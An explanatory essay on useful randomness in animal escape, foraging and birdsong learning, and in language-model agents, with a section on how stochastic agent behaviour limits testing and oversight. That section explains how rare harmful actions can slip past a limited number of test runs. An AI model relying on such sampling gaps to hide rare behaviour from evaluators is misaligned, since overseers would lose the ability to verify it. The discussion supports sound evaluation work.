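# Useful randomness in animals and AI agents, and what it does to prediction and oversight

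## What it means for behaviour to be random or predictable

Behaviour is random, in the everyday sense, when someone who knows an agent's situation still cannot predict what it will do next. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a tadpole leaving its shelter, a poker player or a program that edits code. Some agents do better when their behaviour varies, because they can discover actions that work better than their habitual one and because opponents cannot exploit behaviour they cannot predict. The same variation makes an agent harder to test, because watching it once shows only one of the things it might have done.

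It is a little surprising that randomness can help. In *Why Be Random?*, the philosopher Icard imagines a driver at a stop sign on an empty road who wants to drive straight through but worries slightly about a hidden patrol officer. On the usual Bayesian theory of rational choice, which weighs each option's outcomes by their probabilities, flipping a coin to decide is acceptable only if stopping and driving on look equally good. If one looks even slightly better, the coin picks the worse one half the time. This reasoning assumes that the officer's position doesn't depend on the driver's habits. The calculation would change if the officer studied those habits and hid accordingly. A driver who could learn something by trying both options would also have a reason to vary, although simply alternating might then work as well as flipping a coin.

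### Policies and entropy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. It is deterministic if the same situation always leads to the same action, and stochastic if the same situation can lead to different ones. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, and a single observation is one draw from that distribution. Suppose a customer-service program responds to a certain complaint by looking up the order 90% of the time and refusing a refund 10% of the time. One test will probably show a lookup, which is the same result that a program that always looks up the order would give.

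Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The computer scientists Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, which goes back to Claude Shannon. Each outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log(1/p), so rare outcomes score high, and entropy is the average surprisal:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. In a 50/50 choice, each outcome has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the entropy is 1 bit. In a 90/10 choice, the common action has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits and the rare one about 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If one action is certain, the entropy is zero. Entropy is also the minimum average number of bits per choice needed to record a long series of the agent's choices. It does not depend on which action is the rare one, so an agent that does harm one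 time in ten has the same entropy as an agent that does harm nine times in ten.

Entropy also depends on what the observer holds fixed. If an animal hides whenever a shadow passes and feeds at all other times, its policy has zero entropy in each situation. But an observer who records the hiding and feeding without noticing the shadows will see a mixture of the two, and may well call the behaviour random.

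### Random to one observer, fixed to another

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, defines randomness relative to a predictor and the theory they use. An event is random for that predictor if knowing the current state of things does not change the probability they give it. One of his illustrations is a thought experiment by the statistician R. A. Fisher. A woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and experimenters hand her eight cups, four of each kind, in shuffled order. The order has to be random to her, or she could do well by guessing the pattern. The experimenters know the order throughout, because they need it to interpret her answers.

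A master's chess moves are not random just because a weak player cannot foresee them. Eagle argues that the relevant predictor is a community with its best available theory, and that the weak player can often make sense of the moves afterwards. Studying a fair coin toss afterwards does not improve anyone's forecast of the next one. Eagle also notes that a process can be impossible to predict in each case but easy to predict over many cases. Nobody can predict the next toss, but about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads. Most testing of stochastic agents relies on predictions about many cases.

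The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a fixed computer procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin flips. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who has the seed and the procedure can work out every number in advance, and for that person the entropy of the next one is zero. Cryptographers have a precise standard for how the sequence should look to everyone else. As Finzi and colleagues explain, a generator that meets this standard stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Mathematicians conjecture that such generators exist. Many generators in everyday software are not designed to meet this standard, and an opponent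 can sometimes reconstruct their state from enough output.

### Variation the environment does not explain

Biologists can't read a random seed from an animal, so they have to judge its predictability from its observed behaviour. Behavioural ecologists watch the same individual many times and divide the variation in its behaviour into parts. Okuyama (2020), in *State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability*, defines plasticity as variation that follows the environment, such as temperature or the risk of predators, and behavioural unpredictability as the variation that remains after accounting for the environment, which ecologists also call residual variation.

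Okuyama simulated a forager that moves between identical patches of food. With the numbers Okuyama chose, the best average stay in a patch is 50 units of time. A forager that always leaves after exactly 50 units has no residual variation. Another might also average 50 but leave one patch after 40 and the next after 60, even though the patches are identical. Over a short season, the second kind of forager has more variable gains but nearly the same average. This can help an animal when a big success improves its prospects more than an equal failure harms them, so unpredictability can be useful even without an enemy to confuse.

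Measuring the remainder in living animals takes repeated trials. McPherson, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior*, tested 217 poison frog tadpoles from pools on a river island in French Guiana, including 48 from pools that also held dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles. On each of four days the researchers put a tadpole under a half-covered dish and timed how long it took to come out, and in a separate test they filmed how far it swam. A statistical model then separated steady differences between individuals, each individual's change from trial to trial, and the remainder, which is the scatter left around that trend. Tadpoles that had grown up with predators had roughly twice as much leftover scatter in their emergence times. The two groups did not clearly differ in distance swum, so it would be wrong to call the exposed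 tadpoles unpredictable in general. The comparison also does not show how the difference in emergence times arose. The tadpoles may have adjusted to danger, or the larvae may have eaten the more regular ones.

Researchers have found residual variation of this kind nearly everywhere they have looked. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021), in *Understanding the unexplained*, reanalysed 39 datasets, covering animals from guppies and hermit crabs to elephants, and found that individuals differ in how much residual variation they show. An individual's variation was typically about a quarter above or below the average. Their search for datasets was informal, and they treat the figure as indicative. They asked for at least five measurements per animal and excluded data in which many animals hit a ceiling, such as a maximum waiting time. The tadpole study had only four trials, too few to meet the first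 criterion. It also had a ten-minute limit, but its model allows for that.

The more serious difficulty is that some of the leftover variation may not be random behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can include measurement error, and also orderly responses to things nobody recorded, such as hormone levels, hunger or a change in the surroundings. They expected this to make individuals differ more in their leftover variation in field studies, where researchers control less. They found the opposite, possibly because uncontrolled conditions add similar variation to every animal's behaviour.

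Whether unpredictability protects an animal depends on who is hunting it. In *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability*, Gulotta, Wightman and colleagues (2025) tracked 108 male wild turkeys by satellite. Predators tended to kill less active birds with regular activity, while human hunters tended to kill more active birds with irregular activity. Because the active birds were also the irregular ones, it is hard to tell which trait exposed them to hunters.

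### How a language model produces text

Much of the variation in a language model's output has a known source, because programmers built it in. The model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

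The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. A token with score z gets the weight e^(z/T), and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the tokens' weights. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, and it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token.

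| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.47 bits |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101.)

The formula does not work at a temperature of exactly zero because it would require dividing by zero. Software that offers this setting usually takes the most probable token every time.

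At any higher temperature, the decoder normally samples, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, takes a pseudorandom number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. At temperature 1, the second token's stretch runs from about 0.67 to 0.91, so if the number is 0.80, the decoder picks the second token. At temperature 0.5, the first token's stretch reaches 0.87, so with the same number the decoder picks the first token. Some decoders also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, using settings called top-k and top-p.

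A sampled text is repeatable in principle because the numbers used to sample it come from a seeded generator. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model. Given the same prompt, settings and seed, and controlled numerical conditions, both copies draw the same tokens. A user of a commercial chatbot normally has no access to the seed, so the choice of tokens is random to that user, much as the order of the cups was to the tea taster.

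### Why two runs of an AI agent differ

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. Software reads the model's output as an action, such as a database query or a file edit, carries it out, and returns the result to the model. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the record of its steps is the trajectory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a different token may change only the wording in a chat, but can change the action in an agent. In their example, a few tokens determine whether a customer-support agent looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. Later steps can differ too, because the agent is now responding to a different result.

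Sampling is one source of such differences. Rounding is another, because servers can round the same sums differently from one occasion to the next, which sometimes changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The third source is the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists delays, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services, as well as retries and timeouts in the testing software. Fixing the random seed also does not prevent a web page from changing between runs.

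Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness from sampling. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) reports that coding agents' scores still varied between repeated runs on the same tasks at that setting. Testers therefore face a problem similar to the ecologists'. If two runs differ and nobody recorded what the agent's tools returned, what looks like a stochastic policy may be a consistent response to a changed search result. Unlike an ecologist studying a forest pool, though, a tester can often record the environment and replay it.

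### What an overseer wants to know

An agent's overseer is whoever tests, audits or monitors it, whether the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. Randomness affects three things an overseer wants: coverage of what the agent can do, results that someone else can repeat, and a bound on rare behaviour.

One run per situation is enough to show what a deterministic agent does, but a stochastic agent needs many. If the customer-service program refuses a refund one time in ten, a single run misses the refusal 90 percent of the time, and ten independent runs still miss it 35 percent of the time. It takes 29 runs to reduce the chance of missing this one action in this one situation to below 5 percent.

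A result can be repeatable in two senses. The first is exact replay, which reproduces the same trajectory and requires the seed, the settings, the full input and the recorded responses of every tool. Hydari and Iqbal recommend it for finding out what caused a failure, but warn that it does not show how the agent will behave in use. A hundred replays with the same seed also show only one of the agent's possible runs. The second sense is statistical, meaning that another tester who makes fresh runs should get about the same success rate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces the concern with statistical repeatability to earlier work on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In that work, variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret, and comparisons based on a few runs per task proved unreliable.

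Rare behaviour is the hardest to bound. If an agent does something with probability p in each run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives a p of roughly 3/n. So after 300 runs without a failure, an overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean about a thousand failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

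Such a bound holds only for the conditions of the test, including the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the probability that the support agent denies a customer's request is about 0.1 percent at temperature 0.5, 2 percent at 1 and 8 percent at 2. Outside testers cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many developers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that this Anthropic model ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p setting a user sends. Testers then presumably draw from the same distribution as ordinary users, as the bound requires, but they can no longer raise the temperature to make an unlikely action common enough to see.

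## Prey that flee in unpredictable directions

Biologists have long suspected that some animals escape predators by being hard to predict. A pufferfish that notices a threat may zigzag, and a flying mantis may turn sharply and dive, so the predator arrives where the prey no longer is. Sandhu, Gulrez and Mansell (2020), in *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt*, trace the word "protean" for such escapes to Chance and Russell in 1959 and to Humphries and Driver in 1967. The word comes from Proteus, a Greek sea god who kept changing shape. Behaviour is protean if it is too irregular for a predator to predict in detail where its prey will be or what it will do.

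Some animals move unpredictably only after they have seen a threat, and others do it all the time. Many flies and butterflies normally fly erratically, which may protect them from predators they have not noticed, according to *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy* (Richardson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2018).

### One best direction, many directions taken

Simple geometric models of escape give prey a single best angle, the one that keeps them as far as possible from a predator approaching at a given speed. Yet frogs, shrimps, fish, insects, deer and lizards vary the angle at which they first flee (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022, *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*). The models treat each attack as the only one, but a predator that meets the same kind of prey many times could learn a fixed angle and aim where the prey is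 going to be. Catania reported in 2009 that tentacled snakes do something similar by predicting the turn that a startled fish makes.

According to the protean explanation, prey sometimes flee at a slightly worse angle so that predators can't learn which angle to expect. This works only if predators would otherwise learn the angle and knowing it would help them catch the prey.

Part of the puzzle may arise because earlier models were too simple. A newer model by Kawabata and colleagues, described in eLife's *The great escape*, includes the time prey need to turn and the limited distance over which a predator can attack. In this model, prey have two good options, which are to flee straight away from the predator to outrun the attack or to move sideways to dodge it. The model reproduces the escapes of real fish, frogs and insects. An observer who expected one best direction would see the use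 of two as scatter, but even an observer who knew about both may find it hard to predict which one an animal will take.

*Bigger, faster, but still outfoxed* (2026), a University of Amsterdam announcement on the research news service AlphaGalileo, describes the "turning gambit", a half-century-old model in which slower prey escape a faster predator with a well-timed sharp turn. Researchers at the university tested the model with data from land, air and water. According to the announcement, the original model left out reaction times. If a predator needs time to react, even a turn that the prey makes in every chase can leave it behind, unless it has learned to expect the turn. Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators*, add that prey that turn too early let the predator cut the corner, and that on flat ground they can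 turn only left or right. An animal running on flat ground can therefore randomise little except the side and, within narrow limits, the moment of its turn.

### Measuring irregularity in desert rodents

In *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017) measured how unpredictable rodents' escape paths are. They compared jerboas, small desert rodents that hop on two legs, with jirds, which live in the same deserts and run on four. Owls and snakes hunt desert rodents by predicting where the rodent will be and striking there, so an unpredictable path should make the predator more likely to miss.

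The team trapped wild animals in Xinjiang, in western China, and watched them at night in a fenced area five metres square. A person at each end scared the animal towards the other while two cameras filmed at 30 frames per second. From the films, the researchers estimated a probability distribution for each species, showing where an animal is likely to be one frame later relative to its current position. Many distributions fit a finite set of points. The team chose the one with the highest entropy among those that matched the data's mean, variance and higher-order statistics, because it adds the fewest assumptions. Its entropy is the species' score. Entropy can be negative for a continuous quantity such as position, and only the comparison between species matters.

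On a scale where higher scores mean less predictable paths, the jerboa *Allactaga elater* scored −9.94, a second jerboa species, *Dipus sagitta*, scored −12.60, and the jirds scored −13.91. *A. elater* differed clearly from the jirds, but the difference between *D. sagitta* and the jirds fell just short of statistical significance. Both jerboas moved up and down more than the jirds, and *A. elater* also turned more and varied its speed more. The films covered only five *A. elater* and three of each other species, so differences between individual animals could explain some of these results.

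The score also covers only the next frame and doesn't account for what the animal has just done. A hop that rises and falls the same way each time still raises the score by spreading out the positions, even though a predator that saw the take-off might predict the landing.

The study included no owls or snakes, so Moore and colleagues inferred how well the animals evade predators from how bold they were, reasoning that an animal that escapes easily can safely stay in the open. In the enclosure, the jerboas spent more time away from the walls than the jirds did. In a laboratory test with a dark shelter and a brightly lit floor, four jerboas of a third species spent more time in the light than six laboratory jirds. These results fit the idea that irregular paths make open ground safer. But jerboas also accelerate hard and leap high, which could protect them even if their paths were regular.

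### People hunting virtual prey

Experiments with people can vary the prey's path while keeping its appearance the same. Jones, Jackson and Ruxton found in 2011 that computer-generated prey were harder to catch when their random turning angles spanned a wide range than when they spanned a narrow one. However, a wide range also includes sharper turns, which may explain part of the difference.

Richardson and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Forty students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to keep a small circle over a black ball that flew around them for ten seconds. The ball moved in straight steps and turned after each one. Its speed, step length and turning angle could each be fixed at a low value, fixed at a high value, or changed at random from step to step. Every student saw all 27 combinations.

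The students aimed less accurately as the ball's path became more complex, but making the rules random had only a modest effect. Balls with nothing random in their movement, which typically flew in spirals, were as hard to follow as balls with all three elements random. Speed had a larger effect, and the hardest balls to follow kept a constant high speed and made random turns. Anyone who has worked out a spiral's rule can predict it perfectly, but a person swinging their head to keep up may not manage to work it out. Prey may therefore only need to move in ways their pursuer can't work out in time. Richardson and colleagues suggest that spiralling could protect an insect as well as true irregularity does, while demanding less of the insect.

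Irregular movement may protect prey more in a crowd. Scott-Samuel, Holmes and colleagues (2015), in *Moving in groups*, asked 24 students to follow one square among 20, 40 or 80 on a screen. A border marked the target for the first second. Four seconds later, the squares stopped and the students clicked on the one they thought was the target. Each square's direction shifted by a random angle on every frame, and the researchers varied how large these shifts tended to be. Larger shifts led to fewer correct clicks at every density. The effect grew as the squares became more crowded, then weakened at the highest density, possibly because the program always drew the target in front of the others. When the squares moved in almost straight lines, crowding made no difference. Jones and colleagues had found no such link, perhaps because their prey looked and moved differently.

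In all these experiments, the prey did not react to the hunter. Sandhu and colleagues let people play both hunter and prey. Their 40 volunteers played in pairs on opposite sides of a transparent board with a hexagonal grid, and both players moved one cell per metronome beat. The prey either followed a set path, which was a regular wave, semi-random or random, or steered freely. Prey that steered freely stayed much further from the hunter than prey on any set path.

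Prey on random paths stayed slightly closer to the hunter than prey on the regular wave. The researchers suggest that hunters who recognised the wave hung back to intercept the prey. If so, average distance is a poor guide to danger. The free prey may also have been unpredictable, since the experiment measured their distance from the hunter and not how predictable their choices were. It does show how much prey gain by responding to where the hunter is. *Optimal locomotor strategy for predator avoidance in fish prey* (2026) supports this with a computer simulation. The predator caught simulated fish almost at once when they made no attempt to avoid it, and the faster they turned away, the less likely it was to strike. Randomness is probably most useful when it varies a good escape rather than replacing it.

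### Mantids, dragonflies and spiders

Real predators do not always respond as people do. In *Prey movement, size, and glossiness interact to impact praying mantid attack behaviors*, Wang, Stuart-Fox and colleagues (2025) showed 17 giant rainforest mantids oval targets that crossed a screen either in a straight line or on an erratic path modelled on housefly flight. The mantids were less likely to track the erratic targets with their heads. For large matte targets, the estimated chance of tracking was 79% on the straight path and 47% on the erratic one. Mantids struck only after tracking a target, so an erratic path could save an insect's life.

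Once a mantid attacked, erratic movement gave the target no clear protection. Mantids hit erratic targets about as often as straight-moving ones. They also struck at them sooner, possibly because erratic targets looked more like their usual prey. Erratic movement made glossy targets harder to hit accurately but matte targets easier. The videos ran in a loop, so within a trial a mantid saw the same irregular path repeatedly and could have learned it.

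Richardson and colleagues cite Combes and others' 2012 study of dragonflies attacking fruit flies in the air. The flies rarely tried to evade an attack, and their routine erratic turns foiled more attacks than deliberate evasion did.

In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* (2023), Krama, Munkevics and colleagues tested whether growing up among predators changes how flies turn. They raised fruit fly larvae in jars with or without a jumping spider. As adults, male flies walked in Y-shaped mazes for two hours while a camera counted their left and right turns. In separate jars, groups of ten flies spent 12 hours with a hungry spider. Some flies also ate either a drug that blocks the production of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, or a precursor that the body converts into serotonin.

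| Raised with spiders | Drug | Spread in turning bias | Turns per minute | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 0.11 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Yes | Serotonin precursor | 0.12 | 3.4 | 65% |
| Yes | Serotonin blocker | 0.10 | 2.7 | 35% |
| No | None | 0.08 | 3.4 | 30% |
| No | Serotonin precursor | No clear change | 3.5 | 32% |
| No | Serotonin blocker | No clear change | 2.6 | 30% |

The flies raised with spiders had more varied turning and survived twice as often. The spread in the table is the median distance between a fly's share of right turns and the group's median, so it measures how much flies differ from one another, not how unpredictable each fly is. If half the flies always turned left and half always turned right, the spread would be as large as possible, yet anyone who knew a particular fly could predict its every turn. Krama and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier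 work on another behaviour in which the less predictable groups also consisted of less predictable individuals. A spider that meets many flies once each would have no common bias to learn, whether or not the individual flies are predictable.

The results in the table are evidence against reduced walking as the main reason the flies raised with spiders survived, although Krama and colleagues suggest that it alone may explain their survival. The precursor restored these flies' walking to the normal rate, and 65% still survived. The blocker made ordinary flies walk less without improving their survival. McPherson and colleagues found a similar reduction in movement in poison frog tadpoles raised with predators.

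The spread in turning does not track survival closely either. In flies raised with spiders, the blocker reduced the spread only from 0.11 to 0.10, yet survival fell almost to the level of ordinary flies. Something else that depends on serotonin may affect survival. Faster movement could also help explain why flies raised with spiders survived better, since they climbed faster in Krams, Inwood and colleagues' *Short-term exposure to predation affects body elemental composition, climbing speed and survival* (2016). The spiders could also reach the developing flies and may have eaten the weaker ones before the tests began.

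A drug can change the spread without any predator. Kolbjonoks, Popovs and colleagues (2025) gave developing flies an antidepressant that acts on the serotonin system, and the spread fell from 0.086 to 0.067 (*Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster*). They did not measure serotonin or expose the flies to spiders, so the result is some evidence about where the variation comes from but not about whether it protects the flies.

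### A predator that adapts

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou tested the protean explanation more directly by giving live predators the chance to learn an escape angle. The predators were 28 blue acaras, cichlid fish about six centimetres long that also hunt guppies. A robot underneath the tank used magnets to pull an artificial prey item, and an overhead camera followed the fish. When a fish came within 27 centimetres, the prey fled in a straight line at about 16 centimetres per second.

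The fish first trained in groups to attack the prey and take food from it. Each then hunted alone in 20 trials. For half the fish, the prey always fled at a fixed angle to the fish's approach, which differed from fish to fish. For the other half, the computer picked a new angle at random each time, excluding only those that would send the prey almost straight at the fish.

Fish whose prey always fled directly away approached faster, before the prey had moved, than fish whose prey always fled at a sharp angle towards them. Fish with prey that fled in random directions did not adjust their speed in this way, which confirms that they could not anticipate the direction. But in the 325 trials used to compare capture times, these did not differ detectably between fixed and random escape angles. A fast approach shortened the chase, and prey that fled directly away took longer to catch.

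Fish hunting prey that fled in random directions compensated in two ways. They approached at intermediate speeds, which worked reasonably well whichever way the prey went. When the prey fled at less than 90 degrees, they also accelerated harder after it fled than fish hunting predictable prey did.

A fast approach shortened the chase at every escape angle, so the fish with predictable prey could have caught it sooner by charging every time. Instead, they approached more slowly when the prey was going to be easy to catch. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou infer that the fish wanted an adequate capture time with little effort, rather than the shortest possible time. Knowing the angle therefore saved these fish more in effort than in time, and they lost only that saving when the prey fled at random.

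This is good evidence against the claim that a random first direction is enough to protect prey from any predator that can learn. It does not refute protean escape in general, because only the first angle varied. The prey then swam straight, so the predator had to correct its course only once. Prey that keep turning might force the predator to accelerate again each time, and the energy this uses over a long chase could make it give up or choose other prey. The robot also imitated a fairly slow escape from a distant predator rather than the sudden, fast start of a fish under attack at close range.

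Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think unpredictability may work better against predators that cannot change course once they strike than against blue acaras, which can adjust during a chase. The mantids that Wang and colleagues studied are ambush hunters that commit to a strike in this way. Erratic movement did not clearly reduce their success, but 75 strikes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The fish experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Its comparison of capture times excluded hunts longer than ten seconds, on the assumption that those fish lacked motivation, and it measured delay rather than whether prey would have reached shelter.

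### Error, constraint or skill

Animals might vary their escapes without gaining anything from unpredictability. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou mention that the variation could come from limits of the body and senses, or from several directions being equally good. For example, a startled fish may misjudge where the attack is coming from, or start from a posture that makes some turns slow. Its escape angles would then vary even if predators never learned to predict them.

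Hermit crabs become less predictable in their risk-taking when they detect signs of a predator, according to earlier work cited in *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species* (Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth, 2023). Variation that came only from fixed limits should not increase when an animal senses danger, so this suggests some control over the variation, although the finding is about risk-taking rather than the direction of an escape.

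Winter and colleagues tried another approach and weakened the animal. A sick animal's escapes should vary more if variation is error, and less if varying takes effort or skill. They injected 66 grasshoppers with dead bacteria to provoke an immune response and left another 66 untreated. A device then rushed at each insect ten times while a camera recorded how close the device came before the insect jumped, and how far and in which direction it jumped.

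The sick grasshoppers jumped 51 centimetres on average, against 64 for the healthy ones, and their jumps varied less in length. The variation shrank roughly in proportion to the average jump, as one would expect if weak insects can't jump far, though Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that unpredictability can be physically demanding. The treatment did not change how much the insects varied in the timing of their jumps or in their direction, which matters more for the protean explanation. Winter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pill bugs carrying the bacterium *Wolbachia* took fewer risks than healthy ones but were just as predictable.

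## Young songbirds that learn by varying their song

Researchers can rarely tell from an animal's movements alone whether its nervous system produces the variation in them or merely fails to suppress it, but in songbirds they can look for the answer in the brain. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult tutor, memorises the song, and then practises until he can copy it. His early attempts vary widely. Much of this variation depends on one small region of the forebrain. When researchers silence that region, a young bird's song becomes about as regular as an adult's.

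### Two pathways for one song

Two pathways in the finch's brain shape his song. In the motor pathway, a region called HVC sends precisely timed signals to a second region, RA, which drives the brainstem cells that control the muscles of the voice and breathing. The other pathway, the anterior forebrain pathway, is a loop through the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in learning and controlling movement. It runs from HVC through a region called Area X and the thalamus to a cluster of neurons called LMAN, which also sends signals to RA. (LMAN stands for lateral magnocellular nucleus of the anterior nidopallium.)

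A young bird can't learn to sing properly without the second pathway, although an adult can sing without it. One explanation was that this pathway compares the bird's voice with his memory of the tutor's song and sends out corrections. However, LMAN neurons in adult birds fired no differently when experimenters distorted what the birds heard. *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee, 2005) tested another explanation, that LMAN makes the song vary.

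The researchers injected tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing, into LMAN on both sides of the brain in seven juveniles. The birds typically began to sing again 30 to 90 minutes later, and their songs were much more regular. They scored each syllable's variability from 0, if every rendition was identical, to 1, if renditions differed as much as the syllables of unrelated birds. In the six birds they scored, the average fell from 0.46 to about 0.26, and all 25 syllables became less variable. The order of the syllables also became more regular. By the next day, the variability had returned.

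Earlier researchers had destroyed LMAN in juveniles and found that the song became regular too soon and stayed a poor copy. But those birds often did not sing for several days after surgery, and by then the connections in RA had changed as well, so this slow rewiring could have made the song regular. Rewiring can't easily explain an effect that appears within an hour and disappears by the next day, although it may add to the harm from permanent damage.

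A second drug, which silences neurons but spares nerve fibres that only pass through the area, had a similar effect and wore off sooner, as expected from its duration of action. Tetrodotoxin in a neighbouring region did not detectably change the variability. Tetrodotoxin injected into LMAN also spread to the tissue immediately around it, so that tissue may have contributed to the effect.

Ölveczky and colleagues also recorded from LMAN neurons in singing juveniles. The correlation between a neuron's firing in different renditions averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the motor pathway of adults (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But 13 of the 17 neurons they had traced to RA fired in a pattern weakly related to the song, so their firing was not completely random. Blocking the receptors through which LMAN excites RA also made the song more regular. However, the drug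 also weakens some of HVC's signals, and the experiment could not rule out that LMAN amplifies randomness that arises within the motor pathway.

If LMAN drives the variation, exciting it should make a song more variable. Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, used viruses to give neurons in adult finches one of two engineered receptors, so that a drug would either excite the neurons or inhibit them. Exciting LMAN in four birds made their syllables more variable, and inhibiting it in six made them less variable. Neither treatment changed the syllables' average pitch or other average features. Area X had a weaker, opposite effect, since inhibiting it made the song more variable and exciting it made the song more regular.

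The groups were small, and in test recordings the drug changed LMAN's activity as intended in only four of six brain hemispheres. But the changes in song were within the range that finches show naturally, and females could hear at least some of them, because they called more after songs that males sang while the drug was exciting LMAN.

### How much to explore

A bird that varies his song is exploring, or trying versions that do not seem best now to learn whether they are better. The alternative is exploitation, or singing the best version he has found so far. Most changes to a good song make it worse, but a bird that only exploits may never find a better version.

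In reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward, how much to explore depends on circumstances. In *The Role of Variability in Motor Learning*, Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky (2017) draw three expectations from the theory: exploration should decrease with practice, be lower when more is at stake, and increase when a familiar action stops bringing reward.

Finches meet the first expectation. As a young bird practises, some of HVC's connections to RA grow stronger and others disappear, so LMAN's irregular signals have less influence on the song. LMAN still accounts for about half of the variation that remains in adults. The young birds without LMAN in effect stopped exploring too early, and some AI developers guard against the same problem by rewarding entropy during training.

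Courtship fits the second expectation. A male's song is more regular when he sings to a female than when he sings alone, and his LMAN neurons fire more regularly too. A researcher who recorded only courtship songs would therefore underestimate how much the bird's singing can vary.

Evidence for the third expectation comes from rats. In *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability*, Dhawale, Miyamoto and colleagues (2019) trained rats to make quick forelimb movements for a reward. Over millions of trials, the rats' movements became more variable when they had recently done badly. Establishing this takes a lot of data, because variable movements can also cause failures. Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky raise this problem with a 2015 experiment by Pekny and others, in which people's arm movements became more variable when rewards became less likely.

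### A rule for learning from variation

Variation is useful for learning only if the bird also registers how each attempt turned out. Trial-and-error learning then takes three steps:

1. Add a random variation to the usual action.
2. Compare the reward with the average reward of recent attempts.
3. Move the usual action towards the variation if the reward was above average, and away from it if the reward was below average.

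For pitch, a simple form of the rule is:

change in usual pitch = α × (R − R̄) × ε

Here ε is the variation the bird tried, R is the reward that followed, R̄ is the average reward, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a bird usually sings a syllable at 600 hertz and gets a reward of 1 whenever he sings above 600 and 0 otherwise. He succeeds half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. If α is 0.1, three attempts might go like this:

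| Variation tried | Reward | Reward minus average | Change in usual pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 Hz | 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 Hz |
| −6 Hz | 0 | −0.5 | +0.3 Hz |
| +2 Hz | 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 Hz |

The failure in the second row also raises the pitch, because the rule moves the bird away from a low note that brought no reward. The bird doesn't need to know that the reward depends on pitch, or which direction is better.

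The rule subtracts the average reward to keep the bird's pitch from wandering. If he got a reward of 1 for every song, a rule without the subtraction would reinforce whatever he happened to try, higher one time and lower the next. Subtracting the average leaves 0 each time, so his pitch stays where it is.

Under this rule, a bird also learns faster when its pitch varies more. If the variations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hertz, their average size is about 8 hertz, and the usual pitch at first rises by about 0.4 hertz per attempt. With half as much variation, the pitch would rise half as fast, and with none the bird wouldn't learn.

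When a young songbird learns its song naturally, no one rewards it for good attempts. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that the bird's brain produces its own signal when an attempt matches the remembered song better than expected.

### Adult birds that avoid a burst of noise

An adult bird's song changes so little from one rendition to the next that biologists call it crystallised. UCSF's *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans* (2007) compares the bird's control to that of top athletes and musicians, whose performances also vary slightly. The remaining variation in the song could be noise that the nervous system cannot remove, or it could let the bird keep learning by trial and error.

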